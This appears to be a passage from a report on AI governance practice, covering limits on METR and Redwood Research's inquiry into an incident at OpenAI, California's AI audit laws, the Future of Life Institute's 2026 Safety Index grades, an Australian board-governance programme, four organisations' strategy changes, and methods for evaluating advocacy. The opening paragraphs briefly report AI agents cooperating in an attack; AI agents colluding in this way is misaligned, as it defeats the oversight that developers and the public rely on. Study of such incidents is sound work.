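METR, which had helped invent the frameworks, was one of the groups that investigated the attack. In late August, it and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a report on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily and set the terms. The company limited their inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

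Within those limits, the report gave outsiders a detailed account of how the agents had cooperated. But it could not show whether the company had followed its own procedures, which an auditor would normally check. As is usual for auditors that need a company's permission, METR and Redwood had to choose between accepting its terms and refusing them, and if they had refused, the public would probably have learned much less.

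Outside testing before a model's release has similar weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers paid their outside testers. At OpenAI, external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time, too late to catch dangers from that use. Anthropic promised third-party audits in its framework, but a reviewer found "no independent audit".

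California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that his office called the first US standards for third-party AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only auditors on it may audit compliance with state law. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that California was setting its own rules before national and international standards were ready.

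SB 53 does not require developers to use an auditor, and neither law changed that. The White House's SI Force has asked them to hire one by 31 December 2026, two years before California has to have its register in place. Until the register exists, a company may have to choose an auditor with no official way to tell whether it is competent or will simply go along with what the company wants.

In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed that the state set minimum standards instead of leaving this to the companies. Independent testing would become compulsory during training, development and deployment. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with compulsory audits and shutdown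 powers.

California lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. One would station independent auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on two of the bills, Mowshowitz supports Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". None of the bills is law, and Congress could block them. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed the draft, frameworks in the United States could become largely voluntary again.

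### Grading the companies

Organisations can also press companies for better practice by rating them, which requires no legal powers and can cover firms in several countries. The Future of Life Institute released its first AI Safety Index, which graded six companies, in December 2024. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

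The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They used fixed standards rather than a ranking, so every company could have earned an A. The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

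| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Has published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

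Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received grades above an F partly because both have dedicated safety teams. Comparisons between editions need some care because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military work in 2026, and the panel had gained a member.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their safety frameworks by diluting or dropping earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic will now consider a pause in light of what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

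METR had accepted in 2023 that competition might force a company to continue its work, so an exception of this kind does not in itself contradict the original idea. But METR's version was a last resort that obliged the company to admit the work was unsafe, and a general freedom to take competitors into account is much easier to use.

During the retreat, the five companies with frameworks also published fuller versions of them as deadlines in US and European law approached. The laws may have led companies to add detail, and competition may have led them to weaken their promises, though the legal risk of making firm promises could also have contributed to the weakening. The Index cannot separate these causes, but it does show why publishing a framework is a poor measure of practice. xAI's framework, for example, has thresholds but no procedure connecting them to model release decisions, so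 the company could cross a threshold without breaking any promise.

### Do ratings reward paperwork?

An index that relies on public documents could lead companies to focus on writing better documents. Three of the six domains (safety frameworks, governance, and information sharing) mainly grade what a company has written down or disclosed. Converted to numbers, Anthropic's grades average a B in those three and a C in the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind show smaller gaps in the same direction. Part of the difference comes from existential safety, where no company got more than a D+ because nobody has a convincing plan. Still, publishing a whistleblowing policy would probably be an easier way to raise an overall grade than solving that problem. The scores also do not certify how safely a particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned.

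The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it often cannot tell whether a silent company has poor safety practices or merely poor disclosure. But it argues that other parts of the Index assess conduct. The risk assessment domain covers tests companies have run, and the current harms domain includes models' safety benchmark results and serious incidents. Reviewers can also mark a company down when its behaviour contradicts its documents. They did so with Meta, which had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but was enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

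This fairly answers the claim that the Index rewards only paperwork, but the Index still favours companies that disclose more. That bias is somewhat useful because outsiders need documents to find a broken promise, as the Midas Project's complaint showed. It becomes harmful if a government or customer treats the grade as the result of a safety inspection.

The institute also campaigns, and this affects what it measures. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which received a grant from the institute in 2024. The grant gives her no stake in any of the companies, but someone who opposes the institute's policies could reasonably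 want a second opinion. SaferAI, for example, publishes its own ratings of frameworks, and also supplied the Index with indicators and evidence. AI Lab Watch tracked companies' safety work until September 2025.

### Ordinary companies in Australia

Very few companies train frontier models, but many use AI to choose job applicants or answer customers. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) has worked with such companies since September 2022. Its AI Corporate Governance Program receives funding from the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, and advice from the accounting firm KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian.

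The programme began by surveying 268 company leaders in late 2022 and early 2023. Most did not know where or how their organisations were using AI. Many also thought that no Australian law covered AI, because the country had no AI statute. The institute spent much of its early effort explaining that existing laws, including directors' duties, applied.

The Human Technology Institute's *Awareness to Action*, published in August 2025, describes eight elements of good governance, from clear responsibilities to monitoring (UTS, 2025). The institute's programme worked with the Australian Institute of Company Directors to turn these into practical resources for boards. It also ran more than 15 workshops, held a symposium with the financial regulator ASIC and published case studies of organisations that had begun to govern their use of AI.

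| Activity | Reported reach |
|---|---|
| Directors' resources | Sent to 52,000 members; over 8,000 downloads in the first week |
| Surveys, interviews, workshops and events | Over 1,000 directors, executives and other professionals |
| Workshops | Over 200 leaders from industry and government |
| Webinars, presentations and briefings | Over 20 |

The downloads show that directors were interested, but the rest are outputs. The report also says that understanding of AI's risks had increased by late 2024, based on what staff saw in the workshops. But people who attend a workshop on AI governance are likely to know more about it than those who don't, and the report includes no repeat of the original survey to measure the change. It does not say how many companies adopted a new procedure or stopped using a harmful system.

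In January 2024 the programme asked 90 specialists which elements of governance received the most attention and which were hardest. It found that organisations had tended to write principles and policies, but fewer had set up clear procedures, accountability or monitoring. Ordinary companies, like AI developers, seem able to publish commitments without putting them into practice. In a separate 2024 survey cited in the report, 78% of organisations claimed that their use of AI followed responsible practices, but only 29% said they had implemented such practices.

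Most of the workers the institute interviewed felt that employers had imposed AI on them without real consultation. Yet when researchers discussed the systems with them in depth, workers could describe practical and ethical problems that managers might have missed. In June 2025 the institute published a guide to involving staff at each stage.

The institute also found that busy directors responded better when it presented governance as a way to get value from AI than when it spoke only of risk. They wanted to know what AI required beyond their normal controls, and preferred checklists and examples from similar companies to academic papers. Membership organisations gave the programme a much larger audience than it could have found alone. The case studies took a lot of time to negotiate, and two of the three organisations they covered were KPMG, an adviser to the programme, and UTS itself.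 This suggests that it can be hard to persuade unconnected companies to take part.

The institute concluded that working with boards was not enough, so for 2025 to 2027 it planned to work more with the managers who carry out board policies. It also planned to concentrate on financial services and non-profit organisations. UTS's *AI Corporate Governance Program* lists the first results, including a second edition of the directors' guide in June 2026 and a guide to managing AI risk in financial services in September 2026.

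## How four organisations rewrote their strategies

The Human Technology Institute turned to managers because its work had shown that reaching boards was not enough. Few organisations explain a change of plan so clearly. The Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Partnership on AI and the Centre for Future Generations all now describe implementation as part of how they aim to have an impact, but they mean different things by implementation, and some have changed their work much more than others.

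### The Future Society: from consulting to AI security

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded The Future Society in 2014, said in *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (Mac Donald, 2023) that its work since then had been "mainly about moving from principles to practice". He said the work began with a vision, moved on to principles and frameworks, and had now reached the instruments of AI governance.

The Future Society's early work was less orderly. It started its AI Initiative in 2015, according to the United Nations University. Posts on its website cover a 2016 project on cities in Quito and Paris, a project on architecture, and a US-China summit on AI. EY's early profile, *The Future Society*, gives its mission as advancing the "responsible adoption" of AI and other new technologies, and lists consulting among its activities. The Global Civic Debate also dates from this period, as do the roundtables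 The Future Society organised at the World Government Summit in Dubai in 2018 and 2019.

Its income shows a clearer change. ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* summarises the organisation's US tax filings, which separate contributions (donations and grants) from service income, such as consulting fees.

| Year | Service income | Contributions | Service income as share of revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
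| 2018 | $71,000 | $96,000 | 42% | $232,000 |
| 2019 | $313,000 | $156,000 | 67% | $512,000 |
| 2020 | $56,000 | $895,000 | 6% | $838,000 |
| 2021 | $119,000 | $636,000 | 16% | $725,000 |
| 2022 | $201,000 | $1,870,000 | 10% | $1,076,000 |
| 2023 | $65,000 | $2,107,000 | 3% | $1,194,000 |
| 2024 | $40,000 | $3,264,000 | 1% | $1,927,000 |

In 2019 The Future Society got most of its income from clients. A year later most of it came from contributions, and by 2024 the organisation earned almost nothing from services. Donors can fund advice that no client has ordered, so the new income made it possible to work on enforcement before any enforcement agency existed. ProPublica's figures do not identify the donors or divide spending by programme, so they do not show how much of the money went to that work.

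The Future Society's programme changed more slowly than its income. Around 2022, the OECD's speaker profile *Nicolas Miailhe* still listed three subjects: the global governance of AI, responsible AI for development, and AI and the rule of law. The Future Society ran consultation workshops for national AI strategies in Tunisia and Ghana, and worked on Rwanda's national AI policy, which the cabinet later approved. It also had a project using AI against modern slavery.

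The Future Society's staff were preparing for the AI Act before it became law. In 2022 and 2023 the organisation argued for regulatory sandboxes, issued a manifesto on enforcement and published *A Blueprint for the European AI Office*. *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (January 2024) urged governments and the European Parliament to adopt the text, and praised the planned AI Office and its expert panel. The Future Society later proposed five improvements to the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Stachowiak and colleagues found the same kind of parallel work among American advocates.

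The organisation's staffing supports the same conclusion. Nicolas Moës directed its work on EU AI governance in 2023 and was its executive director by the end of 2024. He had worked on the drafting of the Act and on its enforcement mechanisms, and represents Belgium on JTC 21, the committee writing the Act's technical standards, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*. Few think-tank leaders have that background. But the filings name only officers and some of the better-paid employees, so the skills of the rest of the team are harder to judge.

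The Future Society's criteria for success have changed least. Its website has posts on its "policy achievements" in the AI Act, on a UN resolution that reflected its feedback, and on the Rwandan cabinet's decision, all of which concern the adoption of policy. Its newer work would be better measured by whether the AI Office had organised itself along the lines of the blueprint, or whether developers had changed their testing because of a clause in the code.

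The Future Society then changed how it described its work again. Impactpool's *TFS*, a profile on a job site, says that from 2023 the organisation was concentrating on the research and development of advanced AI. By March 2026, according to Idealist's *The Future Society*, it was offering to help governments "act for security early" and deal with catastrophic and political risks from powerful AI. Its research page now presents its work under security, sovereignty and geopolitics. It may also have renamed its American programme, since one menu in its *Press Room* lists "AI Security Policy" where another menu on the same page lists "U.S AI Governance".

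Some of The Future Society's work matches its new label. It is pressing for common reporting of AI incidents across borders, with early warnings and a coordinated response, and is helping governments, mainly middle powers, to write and adopt rules for powerful systems. Its annual Athens Roundtable used to cover AI and the rule of law in general. In December 2025 the roundtable brought 76 experts together in private to discuss which uses or abilities of AI governments should prohibit, and how to verify that a prohibition is being followed. In November 2026 The Future Society published recommendations for the 30 countries and the EU that had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The first recommendation was to agree on rules that can be verified.

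Most of this comes earlier in the policy cycle than its work on the AI Act. No international body enforces such rules, because governments have yet to write them. So after reaching implementation in Brussels, the organisation went back to formulation at the international level. It brought a useful habit from enforcement, which is to ask how anyone will check a rule before agreeing to it. Filings for 2025 and 2026, once available, will make it clearer whether "security" also reflects a change in budget or staff.

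### The Ada Lovelace Institute keeps awareness on its list

The Nuffield Foundation set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in 2018 to make data and AI "work for people and society". The institute's mission has not changed. Its *Strategy 2025-28*, published in September 2025, sets out five areas in which the institute tries to cause change and understand its own effect. The last column of the table below applies each area to a welfare office that uses software to select claimants for fraud checks.

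| Area | The change Ada looks for | Possible sign at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and law | Specific changes to legal mechanisms, governance or policy | A rule requires offices to test such software first |
| Practice | Different behaviour in regulators, public bodies or technology companies | The office refuses to buy software without test results |
| Understanding and awareness | Better knowledge of how large or urgent a problem is | Ministers learn how many claimants the software wrongly flags |
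| Attitudes and perceptions | A change in how people in politics and the media think and talk | Politicians stop treating a flagged claimant as a proven fraudster |
| Capability and preparedness | New skills, institutions or infrastructure | The office's own staff can evaluate the software |

All five are outcomes, and Ada ranks awareness and attitudes no lower than law. The list suggests that an organisation can mature without leaving awareness behind. Ada has practical reasons for keeping awareness and attitudes on it. An office cannot demand test results until somebody there knows that the software might fail, and claimants' experience may be the first evidence that it has failed.

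Ada also needs to raise awareness because governments are losing interest in regulation. It describes "deregulatory headwinds worldwide" and complains that legislators are reopening agreed rules on AI, online safety and data protection. Governments looking for economic growth may give up these protections in exchange for uncertain promises about AI. Ada therefore plans to help policymakers understand the social, economic and political costs of leaving AI's risks unmanaged. This awareness-raising defends existing rules, and the threat of repeal makes it more valuable, as in the Alder calculation.

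In a more unusual response to deregulation, Ada also intends to study why investors, purchasers and the firms that check AI systems might want risks to be managed even where no law requires it. If the welfare office's purchasing department insisted on evidence that the software worked, a developer would have to produce it even if the regulator had no power to ask for it. The theory of change then assumes that investors, purchasers and checking firms, rather than governments, will supply the pressure. That assumption could fail too, because a purchaser under pressure to cut costs might prefer not to know about the software's errors, and claimants have no part in the negotiation.

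Ada's most practical plan concerns public services. Ada argues that there is often too little evidence to say whether an AI system works as intended, partly because few evaluations are public, and that services rely too heavily on what the industry tells them. It will "advise on, pilot and co-develop methods for evaluation" of new technologies in the public sector, prioritising health and care, education, justice and welfare. In a welfare office, such a pilot might compare the software's decisions with those of experienced staff, check the errors for different groups of claimants, and ask staff and claimants how the software had changed their dealings with each other. Ada also wants to identify which uses improve services and which should be off limits, so the office could keep or drop the software after a pilot.

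Running pilots would take Ada further into implementation than publishing a guide to evaluation, because a pilot needs an institution willing to let outsiders see its failures. The strategy does not name such an institution, specify the number of pilots, include a budget or describe the staff who would run them.

Ada's strategy also does not set out the objectives it replaced, so it is a poor record of what changed. The wording gives a small clue to what is new. Ada will "continue" to work on transparency and evaluation requirements in the public sector and to assess ways of governing AI, but it does not use that word for the pilots or the study of commercial incentives, so those are probably newer. Ada claims to have influenced the governance of biometrics, the design of COVID-19 contact tracing and the AI Act, so it was trying to change policy and practice well before 2025.

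### Partnership on AI's route through pilots

Ada stresses its independence from the technology industry. Partnership on AI, which large AI companies founded in 2016, assumes instead that practice will change only if the companies help to write the advice. Its members, called partners, also include universities, media organisations and civil society groups.

According to Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, the organisation first brings its partners together with outside experts and people whom AI might harm. Its staff and partners use these discussions to produce resources such as recommendations and tools. Some organisations then pilot the recommendations by assessing their current practices, choosing which systems to improve, and reporting on the attempt. Partnership on AI collects the feedback, measures the results and turns them into templates for other organisations to use.

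Suppose the recommendation is to tell people when a picture comes from AI. A news organisation might discover in a pilot that its label disappears when a reader shares the picture. The next version of the advice could address that problem, whereas a list of principles would still only recommend transparency. The pilots therefore address the lack of practical guidance that Morley and colleagues found in 2019.

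The method also gives Partnership on AI access that outside critics lack. The Midas Project had to work from OpenAI's published documents, while a participant in a pilot examines its own practices. But the participant also chooses which systems to examine, and a company is unlikely to volunteer the one that worries it most. The selection of subjects has the same bias. The criteria for starting a line of work include whether partners are committed to it, for instance by funding it, and whether they might adopt the recommendations. These are reasonable tests of whether a project will have any effect, but they make it hard to take up a subject on which every large company would rather have no recommendation.

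Partnership on AI says it will judge its success by three results:

- timely international meetings of diverse participants
- influential, high-quality and accessible resources
- public reports that demonstrate progress in partners' practice, public policy and public understanding.

Partnership on AI could achieve the first two of its three results in a year when no company changed its conduct, because the first is an output and so is most of the second. The third, a progress report, is also an output, but it is more demanding because an honest report would have to cover outcomes, including pilots that changed nothing. Changes in partners' practice appear further down the page, among the outcomes to which the organisation "intends to contribute". This is a modest claim, and probably an accurate one for a body that cannot compel its members.

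Partnership on AI (2025) reports that in 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries, compared with "nearly 100" partners when it drew up its theory of change, and contact with more than 1,000 experts. These figures show that its meetings have become larger. To show that the rest of its theory of change works, it would need to publish how many partners completed a pilot and how many still followed the recommendation a year later.

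*How We Work* is undated, so it is hard to tell when pilots became part of the plan. It describes the results that will define success "moving forward", which suggests a revision. However, convening remains "central", so Partnership on AI seems to have added implementation to its original model.

### One word at the Centre for Future Generations

The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations advises governments on AI, biotechnology and neuroscience. The tech entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and the social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot conceived it in 2021. Sometime between October 2025 and August 2026, it revised its short public account of how it works, and one word makes an important difference between the two versions.

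| | October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explain how a technology works, how uncertain its effects are and how politically contested it may be | Educate policymakers "and those that influence them" about opportunities and risks |
| Influence | "the design and delivery of policy interventions" | Propose solutions and "advocate for their implementation" |
| Team | Researchers, scientists and policy experts | Researchers, scientists, advocates and policy experts |

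The earlier version of the Centre for Future Generations' *Our mission* already covered implementation. It used "delivery" to include carrying a policy out, and it described implementing and enforcing rules as a "never-ending task" with which the centre wanted to help regulators. In the 2026 version, the centre advocates the implementation of its own solutions. Because a government "implements" a think-tank's proposal by adopting it, this can be read as a stronger push for adoption. On that reading, the main change is that the centre now calls some of its staff advocates.

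The wider audience fits this reading. On Coffman and Beer's grid, "those that influence them" are influencers, and an organisation needs influencers more when it is trying to win a decision than when it is helping an official apply one. The centre also dropped a sentence about its commitment to evidence, intergenerational equity and democracy, though it may have done so only to shorten the text.

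The Centre for Future Generations was worried about enforcement before it adopted the new wording. Its analysis of the AI Act, written before the duties on the largest models applied, warned that the law could become a "paper tiger", with unclear rules and too little capacity to enforce them. Another paper proposes investing in AI safety science and hardening models against misuse, but its first group of recommendations aims to build capacity for European competitiveness and includes a unified framework for capital markets. This emphasis suits officials who would rather discuss growth than regulation, but it could equally reflect a belief that Europe will have little say over AI without its own companies and expertise.

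A change of leader may have prompted the revision. Thomas Lingard, whose background is in sustainability and technology, became chief executive in March 2025 (Jenkins-Smalley, *Thomas Lingard appointed as CEO of the Centre for Future Generations*), but the old wording was still in place seven months later. The page gives no reason for the change, no budget and no measure of influence. Its brief history lists conferences, an award, and dozens of articles and reports. On this evidence, outsiders can tell only that the centre has changed its wording and possibly its staff.

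### Funding fashion or learning?

One cynical explanation for all four documents is that the organisations were following donors' priorities, which did change in Europe in these years. In 2022, the European AI Fund wanted civil society to have enough resources to advocate on the AI Act (*Announcing our funding strategy for 2022*). By 2024 the Fund, by then called the European AI & Society Fund, was running programmes to create and enforce rules (*Our impact in 2024*). Organisations that wanted its money therefore had an incentive to include enforcement in their applications.

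Miailhe told Mac Donald that philanthropic money "does not come without strings attached", and that donors are unelected. But he thought private donors often attached fewer or smarter conditions than other funders, which let organisations take risks. Both points apply to The Future Society, whose contributions almost tripled in 2022, in the same period that it announced a "strategic refocus". The money may have paid for a strategy its staff had already chosen, or they may have chosen that strategy to attract the money.

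The dates make the first explanation somewhat more likely for The Future Society's work on enforcement. It published its manifesto and its design for the AI Office before the Fund's 2024 programmes, while most campaigners were still working on amendments. Its founder also gave a reason that did not depend on donors. He said that European data protection law had applied for five years, but authorities still had too few investigators to cover Google and Facebook as well as hundreds of small firms and local councils. He expected enforcement to be harder for AI. This looks like learning from another law's failures rather than from the organisation's own.

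Funders can learn too, so their preferences don't always follow fashion. *Making the AI Act work*, a report for the European AI & Society Fund, argued that "laws are not self-executing" and asked for commitments of at least three years. It warned against moving on to the next subject once the Act was adopted. If the fashion is to leave after a victory, paying for implementation went against it. The Fund and The Future Society may have seen the same problem at about the same time. Showing that one persuaded the other would require grant applications and internal minutes, which are rarely public.

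The documents themselves offer weaker evidence of learning. Ada promises "open sharing of successes and failures", but the lessons it lists are about technology, governments and the public. Its account of when it has most influence lists only things it does well, such as timely research and bringing different groups together. It mentions no failed project or mistaken assumption. Partnership on AI's pilots are a way to find such mistakes, and the progress reports it has promised would be the natural place to admit them.

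Strategy documents also have to attract staff, reassure partners and raise money, so organisations have little reason to dwell on failure in them. They are better evidence of what an organisation thinks its audience wants to hear than of the work it does. In 2025 and 2026, Ada wrote about growth and deregulation, the Centre for Future Generations about competitiveness, and The Future Society about security and sovereignty, all subjects that governments were already discussing. An organisation may need such language to get a meeting, but the meeting may still be about incident reports or the number of inspectors, so its agenda would be better evidence of the work than the strategy is.

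## How the shift to implementation is evaluated

Anyone who evaluates a move to implementation has to ask whether the organisation really changed, whether the change produced outcomes, and whether it was better than continuing as before. These questions need separate answers because an organisation can change its budget, staff and audiences and still achieve nothing, or achieve something but less than it would have under its old strategy.

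Evaluators need different evidence to show that an organisation moved to implementation, that its new work had an effect, and that this work achieved more than the old strategy would have. Suppose the hypothetical Alder Institute moves two of its staff from briefing legislators to commenting on a regulator's draft guidance. Its accounts and staff diaries can show that the move took place. To show an outcome, an evaluator needs something like a new clause in the guidance, and evidence connecting it to Alder's comments. The comparison with the old strategy is hardest, because nobody can observe what the two staff would have achieved if they had kept briefing legislators. The evaluator has to estimate it, perhaps from similar groups that did not change strategy, and those groups will differ from Alder in other ways.

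### Can anyone judge a single project?

Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, thought that evaluating a single advocacy project was almost impossible. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent more than a decade on publicity and on winning over business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. If so, an evaluator who studied only the successful campaign could recommend tactics that the failed campaign had also used.

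Evaluating advocacy poses other problems that evaluating a food bank or a job-training class does not. Opponents adapt, so tactics stop working. Bombarding Congress with phone calls, for example, worked until everyone did it. Progress on an issue may stall for years and then come suddenly, and one group's campaign may succeed because of another's research. Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to make many grants, including some unlikely to succeed, and to judge them together over the longest feasible period. They also suggested evaluating organisations instead of projects, by asking whether an organisation adapts well to events and whether policymakers and its peers take it seriously. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to work out what is happening from informants with their own motives.

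Several evaluators replied in the comments of the Stanford Social Innovation Review. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can help advocates find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer, who later wrote *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, objected that the article had left out a decade of work on new methods. Lisa Ranghelli described a series of reports that had already assessed sets of groups together over five years and checked their claims with policymakers. Teles and Schmitt answered that some of the new tools were judgement disguised as method, such as a "logic model" that was a menu of 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts from which the evaluator picked. They also thought the tools took too little account of what opponents were doing.

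Staff of the Walton Family Foundation disagreed more sharply in a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They had evaluated scores of advocacy grantees by agreeing in advance who would achieve what, how much, by when, and how they would measure it. One grant paid an education group to publish a report on teachers, and the measures were media coverage and downloads. The US education secretary also cited the report in public. Anyone can check these facts, but the foundation wanted to influence policy, and none of them shows that a policy changed. Teles later gave downloads as an example of "vanity metrics" in Firetail's interview *A shield not a sword*.

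But the alternative that Teles and Schmitt offered relies on well-connected people judging their peers, and the two admitted that close personal ties make such judgements too generous. This is a weakness in AI governance because the field is small and people move between its think tanks, companies and government bodies. Outsiders have little reason to accept these judgements without documents to check.

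Their argument is also less convincing for implementation than for campaigns. Hundreds of groups may work for ten years to get a law passed, whereas a consultation on draft guidance has a closing date, a limited number of submissions, and a draft and a final text to compare. This makes it much more realistic to trace one group's contribution, and evaluators have developed several methods for doing so.

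### Outcome harvesting

Many evaluators start with a plan and ask how much of it came true. In outcome harvesting, they start with changes that have already happened and work backwards to find out whether the organisation contributed. Wilson-Grau and Britt (2012), in *Outcome Harvesting*, recommend it for advocacy because nobody can predict the path of a policy well enough to fix the right targets in advance. For Alder, the six steps might go like this:

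1. The evaluator and the people who will use the findings agree on a question, such as how Alder has changed the regulator's work.
2. The evaluator searches documents for changes and drafts a description of each one: who changed what, when and where, and how Alder contributed.
3. Alder's staff correct these descriptions and add outcomes that the documents missed.
4. The evaluator checks the descriptions with independent people who know about the change, such as a former official.
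5. The evaluator sorts the outcomes and uses them to answer the original question.
6. The evaluator helps Alder and its funder discuss what to do with the answer.

The method can uncover unplanned outcomes, including bad ones. For example, Alder might learn that its comments had made the guidance so long that small developers ignored it. But the evaluator can find only outcomes that an informant knows about, and Alder's staff have little reason to volunteer the bad ones. Without the independent checks in the fourth step, the evaluation could easily become a collection of success stories.

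### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis starts from the organisation's theory of change instead. Its aim is to show that the organisation's work was an essential part of a "causal package", a set of causes that produced the result together. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, set out six steps:

1. Define the causal question and decide how large a contribution is plausible, given the size of the organisation's effort.
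2. Write out the theory of change, with its assumptions, its risks and the other influences on the result.
3. Gather the existing evidence on each link.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and identify its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links.
6. Revise the story, and go back to the fifth step if it is still weak.

Suppose Alder trained the regulator's staff to recognise superficial tests. It expected that they would reject some developers' reports and that developers would then test more thoroughly. Records show that staff attended the training and that later reports were better, but the evaluator has no evidence yet that the regulator rejected any reports. The evaluator therefore asks for the regulator's letters to developers. If the regulator never rejected or criticised a report, the improvement probably had another cause, such as a large customer that demanded better tests.

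Befani and Mayne allow a claim of contribution if the theory is plausible, the organisation did what it planned, evidence confirms the chain of results and assumptions, and the evaluator has accounted for other influences. Meeting these conditions rarely provides definitive proof. It would support the claim that Alder's training helped, but not that the training was a better use of money than another campaign.

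### Process tracing

In process tracing, an evaluator asks how likely a piece of evidence would be if a causal claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The evidence is strong only if these two probabilities are far apart. Befani and Mayne give the example of praise from somebody with a stake in a project, who would probably praise it whether or not it had worked. Such praise is therefore very weak evidence that the project worked.

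*Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) applies this reasoning to one organisation's influence on another's strategy. The claim has to be specific, such as that a particular clause came from a particular submission, because "Alder influenced the regulator" is too vague to test. Befani also wants evaluators to investigate rival explanations as thoroughly as the one they prefer.

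### An illustration: did a submission cause a clause?

All the figures in this example are invented. Before comparing the documents, an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Alder's submission caused a clause in the regulator's final guidance. The evaluator then finds that the clause matches a sentence in the submission almost word for word. If the submission caused the clause, such a match would appear with probability 0.4, since officials often rewrite what they accept. If it did not, a match would appear with probability 0.05, perhaps because Alder and the regulator had both copied a third document. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new probability that Alder's submission caused the clause:

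(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ [(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 0.77

The probability rises so much because the match is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

Now suppose that 20 organisations, including Alder, had submitted the same coalition text. If Alder had sent nothing, the regulator would still have received the sentence 19 times. The probability of a match without any influence from Alder's submission might then be 0.3 instead of 0.05. The result is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.21), or about 0.36, only slightly above the starting figure. The match is still good evidence that the coalition had an effect, but the evaluator would need other evidence to show Alder's own part in it, such as emails showing that Alder drafted the sentence or persuaded the others to sign.

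| What the evaluator finds | Probability if Alder's submission caused the clause | Probability if it did not | Updated from 0.3 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text that only Alder submitted | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| The same, if unrelated matches are more common | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Matching text that 20 groups submitted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| No matching text | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The second row shows how much depends on one assumption. Befani warns that evaluators tend to underestimate the chance of finding the evidence if their preferred explanation is false, for instance because they forget that another organisation published a similar paper. Stating the estimates as numbers does not remove this bias, but critics can see exactly which estimate to dispute.

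The last row shows that a missing match does not weaken the claim much, because officials can take an idea without its wording. But if an internal draft already contained the clause a week before Alder sent its submission, the claim would almost certainly be false, even if the wording matched closely.

An evaluator can combine several pieces of evidence, but should count them separately only if they are independent. Befani calculates that ten independent pieces of weak evidence, each one and a half times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 to more than 0.98. Evaluators of coalition work can easily mistake shared accounts for independent evidence. If ten allies say that Alder was decisive because they agreed on that account at a meeting, their statements amount to one weak piece of evidence and should raise the probability only from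 0.5 to about 0.6.

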